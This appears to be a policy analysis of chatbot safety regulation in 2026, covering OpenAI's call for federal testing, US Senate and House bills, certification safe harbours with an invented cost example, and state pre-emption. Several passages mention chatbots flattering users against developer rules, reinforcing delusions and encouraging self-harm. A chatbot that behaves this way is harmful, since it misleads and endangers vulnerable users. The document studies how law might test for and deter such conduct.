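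The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people suing over a company's fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility between the companies that build a model and those that use it. Parliament is split over reviving the idea, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member responded to concerns about innovation by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

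The comparison works for a chatbot that explains how to commit suicide. It fits less well when a chatbot lets a frightened man talk about his strange beliefs, because being heard may also help him accept treatment. A new law would make the most difference to people the product rules don't cover, such as a user who loses their savings after a chatbot encourages them but never becomes ill.

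## Proposals for national testing in the United States

No US federal law requires a company to test a chatbot before releasing it. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to require testing of the most advanced AI models, but the tests it wants mainly concern hacking, weapons and loss of control. The federal bills written for chatbots rely on lawsuits, age limits and parental controls.

### What OpenAI asked for

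On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for common testing requirements, independent assessment, incident reporting and stronger cybersecurity in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists an alignment evaluation before deployment among the demands, but Lehane describes that evaluation as one OpenAI introduced for its own Astra model before wider use inside the company. The proposal for a government evaluation before public release comes from OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

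Only the handful of companies that build the most capable models would have to comply. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would evaluate their models before release, as it already does for some companies under voluntary agreements. The main risks covered by the blueprint are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, misalignment, and progress towards AI that improves itself. Each developer would also hire an outside auditor every year, and organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess its technical work.

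OpenAI wants CAISI to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments", so a bad test result would not stop a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Altman also opposed mandatory approvals on a visit to Washington in June, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026).

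In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi quotes a commentator who found it unclear what should happen if a test suggested that a model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI wants "enforceable consequences" for companies that break their safety obligations, but it does not say whether ignoring CAISI's advice would count as a breach.

An evaluation without a veto would still put some pressure on a developer. If the developer released a model despite a published warning and someone was harmed, it would have to explain that decision to a jury. OpenAI's federal scheme is stronger in this respect than Adam's Law, which OpenAI also supports, because Adam's Law keeps most of a company's risk assessment out of public view. The federal scheme would also avoid the long delays of a certification system, because an overdue evaluation could not hold up a release indefinitely.

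### Whether the tests would reach ordinary conversations

The idea of compulsory tests for a few large models is older than OpenAI's request. An early proposal is the Financial Times article *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*, which Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation carries on its website. It compared large models such as GPT-4 to drugs, which nobody would allow to be sold untested, and argued that governments should require safety tests for the largest models, mainly because of risks to national security.

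The comparison with drugs supports a broader duty than the article proposed. Regulators require every new drug to be tested for harm to individual patients, however small the company that makes it. A testing law modeled on drug regulation would cover a companion app that harms a few hundred lonely people.

OpenAI's scheme probably would not catch a chatbot that reinforces delusions. A capability test measures what a model could help a determined user do, such as break into a power company's network, but a chatbot can reinforce a delusion just by agreeing. Capability is also a poor guide to which chatbots need testing. Replika and Grok 4.3 both did badly in Liao and colleagues' simulated crises, yet OpenAI's scheme would probably leave out Replika, and would test Grok's underlying model for other dangers.

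The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 would probably have gone through as well. It made GPT-4o more agreeable, but nothing suggests that it made the model better at hacking or biology. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, but a change in personality would not trigger thresholds based on capability.

Misalignment is the one item on OpenAI's list that might cover sycophancy. Lehane defines it as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. A chatbot that flatters users against its developer's rules fits that definition. But the blueprint's main purpose is to reduce "the most severe risks", and CAISI would have little reason to assign scarce staff to test for flattery unless Congress told it to. It would also need different staff, because judging a chatbot's conversation with a suicidal teenager requires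 clinical training but not a security clearance.

OpenAI addresses the protection of young people separately. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports regular risk assessments, independent audits and, where appropriate, alerts to parents. Its two sets of proposals would cover catastrophic risks to everyone and conversational risks to teenagers, but neither would require a company to test how its chatbot treats an adult in crisis.

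### The federal bills

At a Senate hearing in September 2025, three parents, a children's safety advocate and a mental health professional all said chatbots need some kind of mandatory safety testing, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Senators introduced three relevant bills over the next six weeks. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sponsored or co-sponsored all of them.

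| Bill | Main rule | Required testing | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | People whom an AI system harms can sue under federal product liability law | None | Introduced September 2025; gained co-sponsors in March 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Companies must keep minors off companion chatbots | None | Committee approved it in April 2026; awaiting a vote of the full Senate |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of the largest models must take part in federal tests before deployment | Yes, for large-scale dangers | Introduced September 2025; does not appear to have left committee |

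The AI LEAD Act classifies AI systems as products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley introduce bill allowing victims to sue AI companies*. This would resolve the dispute, still before the California court, over whether they are products or services. PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing a developer under the bill: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. The bill also treats risks as probably not obvious to users under 18, which would make it harder for a company to argue that a teenager should have known better.

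Individuals and attorneys general would have four years to sue, including over harm that occurred before the bill became law, according to Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. They would have to file after enactment, so the Raines could not simply rely on the bill in the case they have already brought. The bill does not require tests, but it treats a breach of a safety law as a defect. If Congress also passed a testing law, a developer that skipped the tests might find it much harder to defend a lawsuit.

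The GUARD Act has made the most progress. The Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The current text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would require companies to verify that every user of a companion chatbot is an adult, or face a penalty of up to $250,000 for each violation. It would also make it an offence to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it induces minors to kill or injure themselves.

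The committee narrowed that offence. The original bill covered any chatbot that encouraged or promoted suicide, whatever the user's age. Adam Raine's father had told senators at the 2025 hearing that he did not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old in that way either. The committee also barred the US Attorney General from adding requirements the bill does not expressly authorise, so the Justice Department could not use the bill to introduce tests later.

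Civil liberties and privacy groups also object that the GUARD Act's wording is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The bill defines companions to include chatbots that simulate a sustained emotional interaction and engage with a user's "emotional disclosures". A general assistant that remembers a student's troubles and responds warmly might qualify, and the student would then lose its help with homework too.

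The bill preserves state laws that protect chatbot users at least as well, but it could still make part of Adam's Law irrelevant. California exempts operators from risk assessments and audits if they exclude minors, and the federal ban would require every companion chatbot it covers to exclude them.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to OpenAI's request, but is stricter. The Department of Energy would run the tests, and a company could not deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. However, the bill sets no score that a model must reach, and it concentrates on dangers such as loss of control and attacks on critical infrastructure, so a company could comply without testing its model on simulated users in crisis.

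Two bills from 2026 put more emphasis on parental control. Ambrose describes the CHATBOT Act, from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, which would let parents set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off notifications. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would set federal rules on child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

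### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Legislators can also leave testing to government-approved private bodies, often called independent verification organisations. A law can encourage companies to take part by offering a safe harbour. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Lehane describes the bill that the legislature passed in 2026 only as a way of designating qualified assessors, and mentions no such defence. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors", which does not rule out narrower ones.

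The exchange is attractive because private testers can update their methods faster than a legislature can, and companies know in advance what they must do. Whether users benefit depends on who chooses the tester and how much protection the certificate gives.

In this invented example, a company expects to pay $100 million a year to people its chatbot injures. Safety measures costing $30 million would halve that amount. A strict verifier requires those measures, while a lenient one accepts measures that cost $3 million and reduce the damages by only 5%. Each charges $2 million. The table shows the company's total yearly cost.

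| The company's choice | If a certificate gives no legal protection | If a certificate blocks 80% of damages |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $100 million | $100 million |
| Take the full measures without a certificate | $80 million | $80 million |
| Hire the lenient verifier | $100 million | $24 million |
| Hire the strict verifier | $82 million | $42 million |

If a certificate gives no legal protection, the company takes the full measures and skips the certificate, which would cost $2 million and bring no benefit. When certification does protect it, the company hires the lenient verifier and 95% of the harm continues, so the safe harbour leaves users worse off than ordinary liability would.

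The result changes if the company cannot choose its verifier, as under the Future of Life Institute's model bill. If a state agency assigned the strict verifier, certification would be the company's cheapest option at $42 million. Injuries would fall by half, but injured users would still lose most of their compensation.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that assigning inspectors helps. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, who published the results in 2013, assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked. The auditors then reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Rechecking a chatbot verifier's work would be harder, because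 clinicians' judgments of conversations vary more than instrument readings of smoke.

The table also assumes that the company pays for all the harm it causes. Many injured users never sue, and others cannot prove causation. If lawsuits recovered only a fifth of the damage, doing nothing would cost the company $20 million, while certification by the assigned strict verifier would cost $34 million, so the company would not get certified. A voluntary exchange therefore works worst where lawsuits are weak, which is also where users most need other protection.

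The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would create a national market of verifiers for advanced AI. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and emergency orders when a catastrophe is imminent. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. Such a report might lead Congress to change the rules, but only after companies had used overly lenient verifiers for a year or more.

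A legislature that wants a safe harbour could limit what it covers. A certificate based on tests of suicidal conversations should not protect a company from a lawsuit over a user's delusions. The protection could also end when the chatbot changes substantially, and a family could defeat it by proving that the company hid bad results. But each limit makes the certificate less valuable, so fewer companies would volunteer for it.

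### One national rule or many state rules

Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that a patchwork of state laws is hard to enforce, confuses consumers and takes money away from safety work, especially at small companies. Ambrose also fears a patchwork. Lehane adds that federal experts have resources and access to classified systems that states lack.

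The argument is most convincing for tests. If ten states each require 3,000 simulated conversations with the same chatbot, most of the extra work adds cost but little safety. The argument is weaker for rules about conduct, because a company can often meet the strictest state's rule everywhere. Access to classified systems matters for tests on biological weapons but not for tests on conversations about self-harm. OpenAI itself would leave protecting young people to the states, and wants federal law to displace only state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". Even that could cause disputes, because OpenAI's list of risks includes misalignment, and a company might argue that federal law therefore displaces a state rule against sycophancy.

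The White House wants to displace more state law. In March 2026 it sent Congress *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which recommends a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones", as MeriTalk's *White House unveils national AI policy framework* reports. The administration also opposes state regulation of AI development, which it considers "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

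The recommendations make an exception for children, but it may not cover Adam's Law. MeriTalk summarises the exception as covering state laws that protect children. IAPP's *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations* describes it more narrowly, as preserving states' "generally applicable laws protecting children". A law against child endangerment would clearly survive because it applies to everyone, but a company could argue that Adam's Law is not generally applicable because it applies only to companion chatbots. By June, the administration was offering Congress federal laws on children's online safety and age verification in exchange for overriding state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026).

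Opponents of pre-emption can point out that California would lose its child-safety assessments if Congress required capability tests and overrode state AI laws in general. Companies would have to check whether a model could help build a weapon, but no longer whether it encouraged children to hurt themselves. Federal age checks would not replace those assessments because they do not test how a chatbot behaves once someone is using it.

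Congress could make federal law a minimum that states could exceed, as the GUARD Act does for chatbot protections. The AI LEAD Act would similarly displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. To avoid duplicate testing, Congress could also require states to accept the results of a national conversation test while letting them set stricter pass marks.

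The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but let states regulate how companies deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Adam's Law would have a good chance of surviving because it regulates the company that offers a chatbot to children. A company could still object that an assessment before release affects how it develops the model.

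The Senate negotiators' September draft offered more in return for overriding state laws. Stan reports that it included a national duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. But President Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month, and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
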